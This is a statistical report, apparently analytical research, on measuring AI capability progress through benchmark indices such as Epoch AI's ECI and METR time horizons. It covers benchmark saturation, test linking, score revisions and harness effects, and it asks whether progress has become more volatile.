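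An analyst can also estimate each benchmark's ceiling from the data. This adds an unknown per benchmark, and scores of 93%, 94% and 94% could mean either a ceiling near 95% or a slow rise towards 100%. Only scores from much stronger models could distinguish the two, and by then the benchmark is of little use. Checking the questions that the best models get wrong is more reliable but takes expert time. METR tried fixing the ceiling at 99.5%, since people occasionally fail at trivial tasks. On tasks left out of the fit, this predicted success about as well as the original curve. A simpler model that gave every AI model the same slope made the best predictions, which suggests that METR's data cannot support much extra flexibility.

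Of these remedies, only harder tests provide new information about the strongest models, but they are expensive and may soon become saturated too. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, removed some flawed tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated", and the 16-hour notice followed in May.

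Long tasks are also harder to calibrate. METR pays people to do most tasks under timed conditions, but estimates the length of those that nobody attempts or completes. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than estimated, because tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to be ranked among the longest.

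METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Open-ended tasks are less likely to saturate soon, but they require human judgement, which is slower than automatic scoring and adds its own noise.

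Saturated benchmarks may still contain some usable information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. A language model compared pairs of correct transcripts, which are records of how AI models worked through each question. Predictions based on these comparisons of how capable 16 newer models would be on harder questions had a squared error 5.3 times smaller than predictions based on scores alone.

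That figure makes the method look better than it is, because the comparison prediction gave every new model the average capability of the old ones, ignoring the progress usually made in half a year. Without the models' reasoning, which companies often hide for their best models, the method's squared error was three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

Its worst failure for measuring volatility was in early 2025, when it underestimated the first reasoning models because judges from late 2024 could not reliably assess a new way of solving problems. A capability series based on such predictions would have smoothed out one of the largest jumps on record.

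## What changes in the test set do to the estimates

Adding harder tests keeps an index informative, but the analyst has to link each new test to the existing scale through shared AI models or benchmarks. An error in that link can look like a change in capability.

### How one AI model can shift all the later ones

Suppose four successive AI models, A, B, C and D, have true capabilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160. A and B took an old test with a known difficulty of 130. B, C and D took a new test with a true difficulty of 150. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. The analyst doesn't know the new test's difficulty and has to infer it from the scores of B, the only model that took both tests.

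B scores 73% on the old test, which correctly puts it at 140. A typical AI model at that level would score 27% on the new test, but B is unusually good at the new kind of question and scores 38%. A typical model scores 38% on a test whose difficulty is 5 points above its own level, so the analyst puts the new test at 145 instead of 150.

| AI model | Old test | New test | True capability | Estimate |
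|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 130 | 130 |
| B | 73% | 38% | 140 | 140 |
| C | – | 50% | 150 | 145 |
| D | – | 73% | 160 | 155 |

Every AI model that takes only the new test gets an estimate that is 5 points too low. True progress was steady at 10 points a step, but the estimates rise by 10, 5 and 10.

A link error does more harm to a volatility model than ordinary measurement error. The effect of measurement error tends to reverse at the next reading, but a link error persists because all later AI models share it, so a state-space model treats it as an innovation. If the true volatility is 3 and the tests change once a year, with an independent link error of 2 points each time, the apparent volatility is √(9 + 4), or 3.6. With four such changes a year, it is 5.0. Replacing benchmarks more often could therefore make progress look more erratic.

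The link between an old and a new test becomes more accurate with more bridging models, the AI models tested on both. Suppose each bridging model's strength on the new test relative to the old differs from the typical value by about 5 points. With 25 such models, the link error is about 1 point if these differences are independent. If the differences have a correlation of 0.3, the error stays above 2.7 points however many models there are. Some correlation is likely because bridging models tend to come from the same few months and the same few companies.

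According to published notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Both versions use the same formula, but too few results connect the internal and public data for their scores to be directly comparable.

### Benchmarks that enter or leave

Replacing a benchmark causes a sudden change in a plain average of scores. An AI model that scores 90%, 80% and 70% on three benchmarks averages 80%. If a new benchmark on which it scores 10% replaces the easiest one, its average falls to 53%. A logistic scale avoids most of this change because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, but it doesn't account for the AI model's particular strengths.

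Suppose an AI model is scored on n equally informative benchmarks, and its score on one of them alone implies an estimate r points above its overall one. Removing that benchmark lowers the overall estimate by r/(n − 1). If r is 8, the estimate falls by 2.7 points with four benchmarks but only 0.7 with twelve. The effect also differs between companies. Dropping a software engineering test would lower most Claude models relative to their rivals, which would change the jumps in a frontier series that alternates between companies.

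A similar problem produced a large false drop in a price index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured how fast the price of AI services fell at a constant level of capability. Its prices came from archived web pages for most months, but from live pages for August 2026. Of the 242 listings that month, 233 were new to the index. In the first version of the paper, the index appeared to fall by about a third in August, more than in any other month. But the median price change was zero for the 203 AI models with prices in both July and August. In the second version, the index ends in July.

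That check works for capability too. Whenever the test set changes, the analyst can compare the old and new estimates for the AI models that have both. If those estimates also moved, the change of tests is at least partly responsible, since the models have not changed.

### Uneven coverage

Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models, so it has fewer results for smaller ones. Having fewer results makes capability estimates less precise. The capability scale behind Zhu's price index uses 4,605 scores for 782 AI models on 64 benchmarks. Its median standard error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of AI models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth. The weaker models would need about five times as many equally informative scores to be measured as precisely as the strongest.

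Zhu had expected the opposite, because saturation should make frontier models the hardest to measure. The number of scores per AI model seems to account for most of the pattern. Including it raised the share of the variance in standard errors that Zhu could explain from 13% to 69%. The median standard error was also larger for AI models released in 2024 (0.197) than for those released in 2026 (0.097).

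This is good evidence that coverage matters, but weak evidence that saturation does not. Zhu's model assumes that scores have the same scatter everywhere on the logit scale, which makes a score of 99% as informative as one of 50%. Saturation cannot reduce precision under this assumption, so Zhu studies it with a separate measure.

The ECI also measures old AI models imprecisely, but it differs at the frontier, where its intervals widen again. In the Epoch AI data from September 2026, the 90% interval is 15.9 points wide for Llama 2-7B and 9.3 for the original GPT-4. It is 3.8 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Part of this widening comes from shared uncertainty about the scale's stretch, which grows with distance from GPT-5 but largely cancels out when neighbouring frontier models are compared.

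Changes in benchmark coverage can look like changes in volatility. If true volatility is 3 and a model is released every three months, a typical measurement error of 2 points produces an uncorrected volatility estimate of 6.4. If running more benchmarks cuts the error to 1 point, the estimate falls by about a third, to 4.1, even though true volatility hasn't changed.

The last few estimates in a series are likely to be noisier than those just before them, because an AI model's first estimate often depends on a handful of scores, and more arrive over the following months. An analyst who ignores this may conclude, whatever the year, that progress has recently become more erratic.

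### Corrected and withdrawn tests

Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. The hardest tier launched with 50 problems in July 2025 and now has 43.

Suppose the seven missing problems had wrong answer keys, so no AI model could score on them, and the other 43 were sound. An AI model that solved 30 of the 43 would have scored 60% on the old version and would score 70% on the new one. With a slope of 0.08, that looks like a gain of 5.4 ECI points, or nearly five months of progress at 14 points a year. An AI model that solved only 10 would go from 20% to 23%, a gain of 2.4 points. Strong AI models gain more because the wrong keys had marked more of their correct answers wrong. If old AI models keep their old scores and new ones take the corrected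 test, the correction will look like a jump in capability.

The safest treatment is to enter the two versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. They then need linking like any other pair, so someone has to run some of the older AI models on the new version. This gets harder as companies stop offering their old models.

SWE-bench Verified had two faults that pull scores in opposite directions. One, which lowers scores, is that some of its tests reject correct solutions. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the benchmark. The news site The Decoder covered it in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or 82, had such tests. These make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might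 score as little as 84%.

The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the accepted solution can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions. Near the top of the range, a higher score could therefore mean better programming or better recall of the benchmark. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Removing such a benchmark from an index corrects the recent estimates but also discards valid evidence about older AI models, whose scores were too low for the faulty problems to matter much. An analyst could instead keep only the scores of AI models released before some date. But nobody knows exactly when the problems entered the training data, and applying a cut-off date would itself change the test set.

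### Changed test conditions

A score depends on both the model and the software that runs the test. This software, called a *harness*, gives the model each task, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness used for every company and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

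If ARC-AGI-3 had a slope of 0.21, like the original ARC-AGI, the gap between these scores would equal about 30 ECI points, or more than two years of progress. Most of that gap comes from the range near the ceiling, where scores carry little information. If the higher score were 99% instead of 99.9%, the gap would be 19 points. Either way, a series that used the standard harness for earlier AI models and OpenAI's features for Astra would contain a very large false innovation.

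The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other AI models' scores, and it is also the right score for a volatility model. The 99.9% may be more relevant to someone who wants to know what the best available system can do. A series of such scores would also be legitimate, but each AI model would need a harness suited to it, and the series would measure progress in harnesses and AI models together.

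The amount of reasoning an AI model does also affects its score. In an early edition of Epoch AI's ECI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 in its standard setting and 142.5 with extended reasoning allowed, a difference of almost four months of progress. Aigazine reports that the index has since stopped scoring settings separately and uses each AI model's best result. This is simpler, but it favours AI models that testers have run in many settings, since the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

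### Past estimates also change

Epoch AI fits the ECI to all AI models and benchmarks jointly, so new results can change old scores. It notes that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". The early edition covers 147 AI models, the newest from September 2025. Comparing it with the edition of 1 September 2026 shows how far some scores moved.

| AI model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change |
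|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.0 | 129.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.7 | 142.0 | +2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |

Vicuna-13B's move is unsurprising, because its interval in September was still 21 points wide. Kimi K2's is more troubling, because its early score lies outside its September interval of 137.4 to 142.4. The switch to best results may explain some of these changes, and new test results may explain others.

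Twenty-two AI models released in 2025 have a score for only one setting in the early edition and also appear in the September edition. The estimates for 20 of them rose between the two editions, and the median change across all 22 was an increase of 1.1 points. Most of them lie between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the scale's two fixed points. The distance between those two could not change, but more of the progress now falls in the earlier part of the period.

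Changes in the test set can reverse the sign of an innovation. In the early edition, OpenAI's o3 scores 144.3 in its better setting, 5.7 points below GPT-5. In the September edition it scores 147.1, only 2.9 points below. GPT-5 was released 113 days after o3, and a trend of 14 points a year predicts a gain of 4.3 points in that time. GPT-5 was a positive surprise of 1.4 points in the early edition and a negative surprise of 1.4 points in the later one.

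Revisions also change which AI models count as record-setters. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but in its September data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. The longest lead on the index was GPT-4's, which Epoch AI reports lasted roughly a year after the model's release in March 2023. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus, which ended that lead, scores only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4.

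A frontier model's score can change within months. In late April, the technology website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported a score of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a 90% interval of about 155 to 161. The news site ProPakistani reported 160 in June, and by September the score was 161.7, above the April interval.

A series built from scores as first published would mix revisions with progress. GPT-5.5 Pro's first score was 159 and Claude Fable 5's was 161, a difference of 2 points. The difference was 1 point within the June edition and 0.8 within the September edition.

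The same problem affects the evidence from Claude Fable 5.2, whose November score was about 6 points above Epoch AI's September trend line. If the 3-point revision to GPT-6 Astra's score also applied at Fable 5.2's level, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, which is about 3 points above the trend line. We can't be sure that the revision applied at that level, because it may reflect new results for GPT-6 Astra itself.

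Forecasters have to decide in advance which edition of the scores counts. The prediction-market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, on Manifold, uses the scores that Epoch AI reports at the end of the year, though the person who settles the question can adjust them if their meaning changes. The possible answers are 5-point brackets, one of which ends at 175. With the record at 174, a revision of little more than a point could decide the outcome without any new model release.

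### Remedies

Fixing a set of anchor benchmarks can stop new tests from altering old estimates. Zhu first fitted ten benchmarks that had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still distinguished between later AI models. Zhu then held their difficulties and slopes constant while estimating everything else, so a new benchmark with few scores cannot change the part of the scale that connects the periods before and after that date.

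But any fault in the anchors then affects the whole scale. On six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test, AI models released in different years scored differently even at equal estimated capability. This could be because later AI models had seen the questions in training, though those from different years also differ in other ways. Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

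Removing the six suspect anchors barely changed the ranking of the AI models (a rank correlation of 0.998) but substantially changed the distances between them. Zhu's price index depends on these distances because it uses the increase in price per unit of capability. When capability estimates were taken at face value, the estimated annual fall in prices went from 59% to 32%. Under the paper's main method, which allows for measurement error, it went from 40% to 29%, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference. Volatility also depends on distances, so a stable ranking is no evidence that a volatility estimate is stable.

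Joint refitting, which the ECI uses, can correct a bad link between two tests once more AI models have taken both. It also puts every AI model in an edition on the same scale. However, past estimates keep changing with each refit. Fixing two numbers, as Ho and colleagues do, does not prevent this, because the other distances can still change, as they did for the AI models of 2025.

Archived editions show these changes. The latest edition is usually best for studying changes in volatility, since it uses the most evidence. Judging whether a past forecast was reasonable requires the edition the forecaster had. An analyst can also fit the volatility model to several editions. If a rise in volatility appears in only one of them, it probably comes from the revisions.

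The volatility model should also account for the uncertainty of each estimate, including errors that AI models share. Calculating volatility in each set of capabilities drawn from a Bayesian fit and then averaging the results counts measurement error twice, because the estimates already contain error and each set adds more random variation around them. With a true volatility of 3, quarterly releases and independent errors of 1 point, the uncorrected estimates give a volatility of 4.1 and the drawn sets give about 5.0.

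A better method is to use the sets to calculate the size of the errors and their correlation between AI models, then set the measurement error in the state-space model to match. A link error would then appear as an error common to all the AI models after a change of tests, and would be less likely to show up as progress in the estimates. Fitting the benchmark scores and the volatility in a single model would be better still, but harder to compute.

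Finally, the analyst can leave out each benchmark in turn and repeat the whole analysis, which means 41 refits for the ECI's 41 benchmarks. If volatility seems to have doubled but the increase disappears without one coding test, the increase probably comes from that test. The analyst should also leave out closely related benchmarks together, because removing one of five similar coding tests changes little. Leaving out bridging models in the same way would have exposed the problem in the invented example, where the link between the tests depended entirely on B.

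## Whether AI progress has become more erratic

Epoch AI's scores cover too few releases for a full stochastic volatility model to tell us much, but they are enough for a simple check of whether the volatility of AI progress has changed. The calculation below, done for this report, allows one volatility for earlier releases and another for later ones. It uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 for the AI models that set a record between 9 April 2024 (roughly when progress sped up) and 9 June 2026.

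### Comparing the two halves of the record

The record rose from 127.6 to 162.5 in those 26 months, and I use that rate of 16.1 points a year as the drift. The table below gives the innovation at each new record, both unscaled and divided by the square root of the gap in years.

For example, o1 came out 96 days, or 0.263 years, after o1-mini. The drift would have added 4.2 points in that time, but the record rose by 6.0, so the innovation is +1.8. Dividing by √0.263 gives a scaled innovation of +3.5.

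| AI model | Release | ECI | Gap in days | Innovation | Scaled innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 34 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 38 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 84 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 | +1.8 | +3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 104 | −2.6 | −4.9 |
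| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 16 | +1.7 | +8.2 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 55 | −2.0 | −5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 58 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 | −2.4 | −5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 | +0.9 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 | −1.3 | −3.4 |
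| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 28 | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 49 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 47 | −1.3 | −3.6 |

This comparison leaves out the middle of the fifteen steps, the one to GPT-5, so each half has seven. The average squared scaled innovation is 24.4 in the earlier half and 15.0 in the later half, so the later variance is 0.62 times the earlier one. Volatility, the square root of the variance, falls from 4.9 to 3.9. Progress therefore looks slightly steadier than before.

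But there are only seven steps on each side. If volatility had stayed constant and the innovations followed a bell curve, the ratio of the two variances would fall between 0.2 and 5 in 95% of cases, and it would be at least as far from 1 as 0.62 about half the time. These data are compatible with anything from a fall in volatility of about two-thirds to a rise of about three-quarters.

### How much the choices matter

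The ratio also depends on some fairly arbitrary choices.

| Version of the calculation | Later variance divided by earlier variance |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.62 |
| Separate drift for each half | 0.61 |
| Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 | 0.38 |
| Reasoning models only | 0.48 |
| Mid-2026 edition of the scores, ending in April 2026 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March instead of 31 March | 0.78 |
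| Without Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.11 |

None of these ratios is statistically significant. Most are below 1, but this adds little evidence because all seven versions use largely the same AI models.

The direction of the result depends on one AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It held the record for only 16 days before o3 beat it by 2.4 points. Because the gain came so quickly, it is the largest scaled innovation in the series and accounts for 40% of the earlier half's variance. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 to o3 is a single, unremarkable step of 120 days, and volatility appears to have risen slightly. Even moving Gemini 2.5 Pro's release date by six days, to the date in Epoch AI's mid-2026 edition, raises the ratio from 0.62 to 0.78.

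We can extend the series to the autumn by measuring each step within one edition of the scores. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra's September score of 166 was about 3.5 points above Claude Fable 5's. Claude Fable 5.2 followed 67 days later and beat Astra by 5 points in the November edition. This skips Claude Fable 5.1, whose September score of 164 fell between those of Fable 5 and Astra. Adding both steps to the later half gives a ratio of 0.58.

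Claude Fable 5.2's scaled innovation is +4.8, only slightly above the typical size of 4.4 for the whole series. About 28% of innovations should be at least that large in either direction. The release was therefore unremarkable by the standards of the previous two years, though it was near the upper edge of Epoch AI's forecast interval. This is partly because Astra, the starting point for this step, was already above the trend line in the November edition.

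The next release could easily change the result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2. If Astra gets an ECI score of 176, 2 points above Fable 5.2, that step alone would contribute more to the later variance than the seven steps up to Claude Fable 5 combined, and the ratio would rise from 0.58 to about 1.03. Yet a 2-point error would be ordinary in comparing two new AI models.

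Short gaps like this have become common. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Perfectly smooth progress would also produce this turnover if several companies had similarly capable models and released new ones often, so the turnover is not necessarily a sign of erratic progress.

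### Measurement error could produce all the scatter

So far, the calculation has treated every departure from the drift as a real change in capability. If capability instead rose perfectly smoothly, independent errors of about 1 point in each AI model's score would be enough to produce all the scatter.

Epoch AI's published intervals are wide enough to allow errors of this size. The 90% interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, a typical error of 0.9 points. For Claude Fable 5, it runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a typical error of 2.0 points. The typical error averages 1.5 points over the fourteen records other than the two anchor models.

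If those errors were independent, they would produce an average squared scaled innovation of 34 in the earlier half and 40 in the later half, even with no true volatility. The actual averages are 24 and 15. Errors that neighbouring frontier models share would cancel, but we don't know how large the shared part is.

The table shows the volatility left over after subtracting the expected effect of independent errors.

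| Typical independent error | Earlier volatility | Later volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 points | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 points | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 point | 2.6 | 0 |

Volatility falls in every row, but each row assumes that the error was the same in both halves. If the error fell from 1 point to 0.5 as Epoch AI collected more results, volatility would have risen from 2.6 to 3.2. If the error grew from 0.5 to 1, volatility would have fallen from 4.5 to zero.

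Measurement error tends to reverse at the next reading, so the correlation between successive innovations gives some indication of how much of the scatter is error. The correlation would be about −0.5 if all the scatter were measurement error and close to zero if none of it were. In the series above it is −0.32.

Taken at face value, this implies a typical error of just under 1 point and a true volatility of about 2.4. But a correlation calculated from fifteen steps has a typical error of about 0.26. Changing the correlation by that much in either direction gives a volatility from zero to 4.0.

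### Following one company at a time

The next calculation uses the same September scores but follows the main models of three companies separately, so it includes disappointing releases, which the record series leaves out. OpenAI's series runs from GPT-4o through o1, o3 and GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, without the Pro and Codex versions. Anthropic's runs from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 5, with Sonnet models filling the gap between the third and fourth generations of Opus. Google DeepMind's runs from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

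The three series have similar drifts, at 15.0 points a year for OpenAI, 14.6 for Anthropic and 15.5 for Google DeepMind, but their volatilities differ more.

| Company | Steps up to 7 August 2025 | Volatility | Later steps | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 4.1 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | 3.4 |

Volatility rose at OpenAI, stayed the same at Anthropic and fell sharply at Google DeepMind. If AI progress in general had become more erratic, we would expect a rise at all three.

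Still, each change depends mostly on one or two releases. OpenAI's later figure comes almost entirely from GPT-5.1, which scored 0.4 points below GPT-5, and GPT-5.2, which scored 3.7 points higher four weeks later. If GPT-5.1's score was about 2 points too low, most of the apparent rise disappears. Google DeepMind's earlier figure comes mainly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 9 points above Gemini 2.0 Pro and came out less than two months later.

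Pooling the 25 steps gives a variance ratio of 0.47, or 0.94 without the jump to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With this many steps, ratios between about 0.3 and 3.2 are compatible with no change. This range is narrower than the one for the record-setters, but still too wide to rule out a substantial rise.

### Whether AI models have become more specialised

The main evidence that the specific parts of scores have grown is Krakauer's comparison of four periods, which uses tests of knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and coding (HumanEval).

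| Period | AI models | Average correlation between tests | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The 64% is almost no evidence of a change, since random scores for four AI models would give a similar figure.

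The paper also reports tentative signs of a second factor, with second eigenvalues of 1.24 for the first period and 1.88 for the last, both above the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1. But the calculation divides by the number of AI models when computing standard deviations and by one less when computing correlations, which inflates every eigenvalue. The effect is negligible in large samples, but it adds a half in the first period, which has three AI models, and a third in the last, which has four. The correct values are about 0.83 and 1.41, so the first period falls below the threshold. The paper's appendix uses correctly scaled eigenvalues, but only for the two middle periods.

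Those middle periods allow a fairer comparison. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77% on a set of five tests that adds graduate-level science, with seven AI models in each period. Krakauer argues that this fall must reflect real differences between AI models, since a six-month period contains almost no time trend.

The fall in the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 could also be due to chance. For a single pair of tests, correlations of 0.90 among eight AI models and 0.73 among seven differ by less than one standard error. The correlations may also have fallen because the range of general capability narrowed, since a wide range raises all of them. The earlier period lasted thirteen months, compared with six for the later one, and included AI models as far apart as Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4. If the range became 45% narrower in the later period and the specific parts stayed the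 same size, the average correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.73.

Saturation could have narrowed the range of scores in this way. Between the two periods, the average score on the five tests rose from 59% to 80%. On a logistic curve, a given difference in capability produces a score difference about a third smaller at 80% than at 59%. If the test-specific scatter stayed the same in percentage points, this narrowing alone would lower an average correlation of 0.90 to about 0.80, which is more than half the observed fall. The effect would be smaller if the ceiling also compressed the test-specific scatter.

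Krakauer also tested for a break by adding AI models one at a time and recalculating the first component's share. The test found a change in early 2024 (p = 0.004), but each value is calculated from all the AI models used for the previous one, so the values are far from independent. Krakauer warns that the test does not separate a trend over time from a change in structure.

Removing the first component makes the average correlation between tests negative, whether or not there is any specialisation. When five tests load equally on that component, what remains of each AI model's scores must add up to zero, so the ten remaining correlations average about −0.25. The observed average of −0.24, with seven of the ten negative, therefore adds little to the argument for hidden specialisation. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition maths and graduate-level science still go together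 (+0.59), as do school maths and coding (+0.53). This suggests that AI models have different strengths, but not that the differences have grown.

### How many releases a clear answer would take

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of steps needed in each half is roughly

n = (5.6 / ln(variance ratio))²

The 5.6 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84), where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection. If volatility doubles, the variance ratio is 4, so n is (5.6 / 1.39)², or about 16. Since April 2024, there has been a new record every 53 days on average.

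| True rise in volatility | Steps needed in each half | Time needed for each half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 157 | 23 years |
| 50% | 48 | 7 years |
| 100% | 16 | 2.3 years |

With only seven steps in each half, the test would detect a true doubling about 39% of the time and a 50% rise about 16% of the time. Finding no significant rise is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and almost none against a smaller increase.

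Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume no measurement error. If the true volatility is 2.4 and the typical error is just under 1 point, as the order of the innovations suggested, then most of the variance at a gap of 53 days is error. Doubling the volatility would then less than double the total variance, so the test would need about 70 steps in each half instead of 16, or about ten years of data per half.

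### What a doubling would mean for forecasts

A doubling of volatility would matter a great deal to forecasters even if they could not detect it. At a drift of 16.1 points a year, the record would reach about 190 a year after Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174. The forecast's error comes from next year's innovations and from uncertainty about the drift. If volatility is 4.4, the drift estimated from 26 months of data has a typical error of 3.0 points a year.

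The table gives 90% intervals for two ways of dividing the past scatter. The second row includes the error in the current score. In the last column, volatility doubles for the coming year, while the uncertainty about the drift stays the same.

| Assumption about past scatter | Volatility unchanged | Volatility doubled |
|---|---|---|
| All innovation, with a volatility of 4.4 | 181 to 199 | 175 to 206 |
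| Part error, with a volatility of 2.4 | 185 to 195 | 182 to 199 |

In the first row, a doubling raises the upper end by almost 7 points, or about five months of progress at the usual speed. The lower end falls to 175, which would mean almost no progress for a year, as happened in the year after GPT-4's release.

A volatility that stays at 4.4 gives about the same margin as one that doubles from 2.4. Learning how much of the past scatter was measurement error would therefore help a forecaster as much as learning whether volatility has doubled.

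Epoch AI's forecast interval widens more slowly, from 8.0 points in June 2026 to 10.1 points in January 2027. Its method assumes that records vary randomly around a straight line, so a surprisingly high or low score has no effect on later scores. The calculation above assumes that each surprise permanently shifts the level from which progress continues. The scores fit both assumptions. The thirteen reasoning models in the record series are typically only 1.2 points from Epoch AI's line, but two years may be too short to tell the two assumptions apart.

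Traders on Manifold were less confident than either method. In April 2026, the record ECI score was about 159. A copy of the market on the year's highest score from that month shows that traders gave a 28% chance to a score between 170 and 175, 26% to one between 175 and 180, and 8% to 185 or more. Their 90% range ran from about 161 to a little over 185. From the same starting point, the calculation with a volatility of 4.4 gives 163 to 177.

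This doesn't show that the traders expected volatility to rise, because they also had to allow for a change in the speed of progress and for revisions to the index, and the market was small. November's record of 174 was in the bracket they thought most likely and inside the narrower interval, so the outcome so far favours neither.

### What better data would allow

Epoch AI's September table has scores for about 230 AI models, but the record calculation uses only 16 of them. The others could help, even when they add no innovations. For example, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. If the usual gaps between large and small versions were known, the scores of all three together would give a better estimate of the company's level that day.

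More accurate scores would shorten the wait considerably. In the example with a volatility of 2.4, halving the measurement error would mean that detecting a doubling took about 27 steps in each half instead of about 70. Testers could reduce the error by running every frontier model on the same large set of unsaturated benchmarks soon after release. Epoch AI could also help by publishing how the errors in different models' scores correlate.

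More companies would provide more innovations over the same period, but companies learn from each other and buy the same chips, so their innovations are unlikely to be independent. If k companies release AI models at about the same times and their innovations correlate at ρ, then n steps are worth only

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

independent ones for estimating volatility. Six companies with 25 steps between them in each half would seem to be more than enough to detect a doubling. With a correlation of 0.5, however, the 25 steps are worth only about 11, which is fewer than the 16 needed even with perfect measurement.
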